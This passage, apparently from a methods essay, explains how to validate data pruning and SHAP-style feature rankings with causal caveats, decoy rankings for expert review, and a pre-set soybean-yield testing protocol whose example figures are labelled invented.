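None of these tests can show that a variable causes the outcome. Suppose irrigated farms average 60 bushels per acre and unirrigated ones 50, but better soil on the irrigated farms accounts for 6 of the 10 extra bushels. If the table has no soil column, irrigation will pass every predictive test, but a farmer who installs it will gain 4 bushels per acre instead of 10. Verdinelli and Wasserman similarly warn that interpreting interventional Shapley values causally requires assuming that no unmeasured variable affects both the input and the outcome.

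A feature with a LOCO of zero can still affect the outcome. If irrigation raises yield only by raising soil moisture, and the table records moisture accurately, irrigation has a LOCO of zero. The team can safely delete it from a prediction model, but stopping irrigation would still lower yield.

To support their advice on irrigation, Francis and Darr would need a trial that randomly assigns irrigation to strips within the same fields. Random assignment makes soil and farming practice similar, on average, across irrigated and unirrigated strips. Where a trial is impossible, a team can look for a rule that changed irrigation for reasons unrelated to the land, such as a water restriction that stopped at a district boundary, or it can adjust for the common causes it has measured. Agronomists can name common causes that the dataset lacks.

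### An expert check that can fail

A team can measure how often its experts approve bad results by mixing the real ranking with decoys, which are rankings from models that it has damaged on purpose:

- It prunes the data badly enough that the retraining test fails, then trains and explains a model as usual.
- It shuffles the outcomes before training, so that the model learns nothing true.

The shuffled version is the easier decoy because experts only need to recognise nonsense to reject it. Harmful prunings are a better test because their rankings may look as sensible as the real one. The team should also include rankings from the full model to check that the experts don't reject every ranking, which would make their judgments uninformative.

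Before anyone sees a result, each expert records which of the original columns should matter, in which direction and under what conditions. The experts then judge every ranking separately, without seeing accuracy figures or knowing its source. The rankings should show the direction of each effect, as the asthma rule did.

Suppose six experts each judge four decoys. Their approval of the real ranking means little if they approve 17 of the 24 decoys, as in the earlier calculation with a 70% approval rate for harmful prunings, and much more if they approve only 5. But even if the verdicts were independent, 5 approvals out of 24 would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 7% to 42%. The team therefore has to write down beforehand how many approved decoys would make it disregard the check, and what it will do if the experts reject the real ranking.

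Before experts judge a feature ranking, the team should check that repeated runs and equally accurate models give similar lists. *An Integrated Machine Learning Framework for Multi-Disease Prediction with Feature Selection* compared the top 30 SHAP variables across five splits of the data. Two splits typically shared 18 to 25 variables when the models used every column, but only 11 to 13 after feature selection. Experts who see one list from a pruned model may therefore be judging variables that ranked highly only because of how the data was split.

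Researchers have tried several of these parts. The educators in *Trusting the Explainers* recorded their expectations first, then saw a falsified explanation among the real ones. Algeffari and colleagues set a threshold in advance but softened it when the result fell short. Using deliberately harmful prunings as decoys and combining all the parts into one check is a proposal. Its value would depend on how well experts can tell the rankings apart.

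### A protocol for the soybean data

Suppose a team has 12 seasons of soybean records and wants to show that pruned data predict a new season's yields about as well as the full data do. The margins and results here are invented.

1. The team defines drought by rainfall and sets its margins before pruning. It will accept a rise in error of up to 2% overall and 5% in drought seasons.
2. It holds out one whole season at a time and leaves that season unpruned. It prunes the other 11, using only those seasons to choose how much to remove.
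3. It trains models on the full data, the pruned data, and data cut to the same size at random, with ten random seeds each.
4. It plants known faults in some training records, such as a temperature sensor stuck at one value. It counts how many of these the algorithm removes, and how many genuine drought records go with them.
5. It shows agronomists 50 deleted and 50 kept records in random order, without saying which are which, and asks them to mark the faulty ones.

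The agronomists' task in step 5 is also a proposal, and it suits row pruning better than any SHAP ranking. They look at the weather and yield in each record, where they can tell a stuck sensor from a real drought. The algorithm is probably finding bad data if they mark 30 of the deleted records and 5 of the kept ones as faulty, but probably not if they mark 8 of each.

Suppose the pruned model's error is 0.5% higher on average across the 12 seasons, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between seasons. The upper 95% limit on the average increase is about 1.5%, so the pruning passes overall, though perhaps by less than it seems because the 12 training sets overlap. Three of the seasons were droughts, and in those the error rose by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With only three seasons, the upper limit is 7.7%, and the pruning fails.

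After that failure, the team can't rule out a loss larger than it agreed to accept, though pruning may not have harmed the drought predictions. It should therefore use the full data or wait for more drought seasons. A team that expects this problem can exempt drought records from pruning at the start, which lowers the risk, but it will still have only the same three drought seasons for testing.

| Result | What the team should do |
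|---|---|
| The upper limit exceeds 2% overall or 5% in droughts | Reject the pruning and restore the records |
| Randomly cut data predict as well as the pruned data | Drop the claim that the algorithm picks the right rows |
| The algorithm removes genuine droughts along with planted faults | Change the algorithm and test it on seasons it has not yet used |
| Agronomists find as many faults in kept records as in deleted ones | Drop the claim that pruning cleaned the data |
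| SHAP or LIME gives an unexpected ranking | Look for a leak, a proxy or a coding error |

An unexpected feature ranking would not by itself invalidate the pruning. If the pruning had failed the drought test, a SHAP plot with rainfall at the top would not validate it, even if every agronomist approved of the plot.
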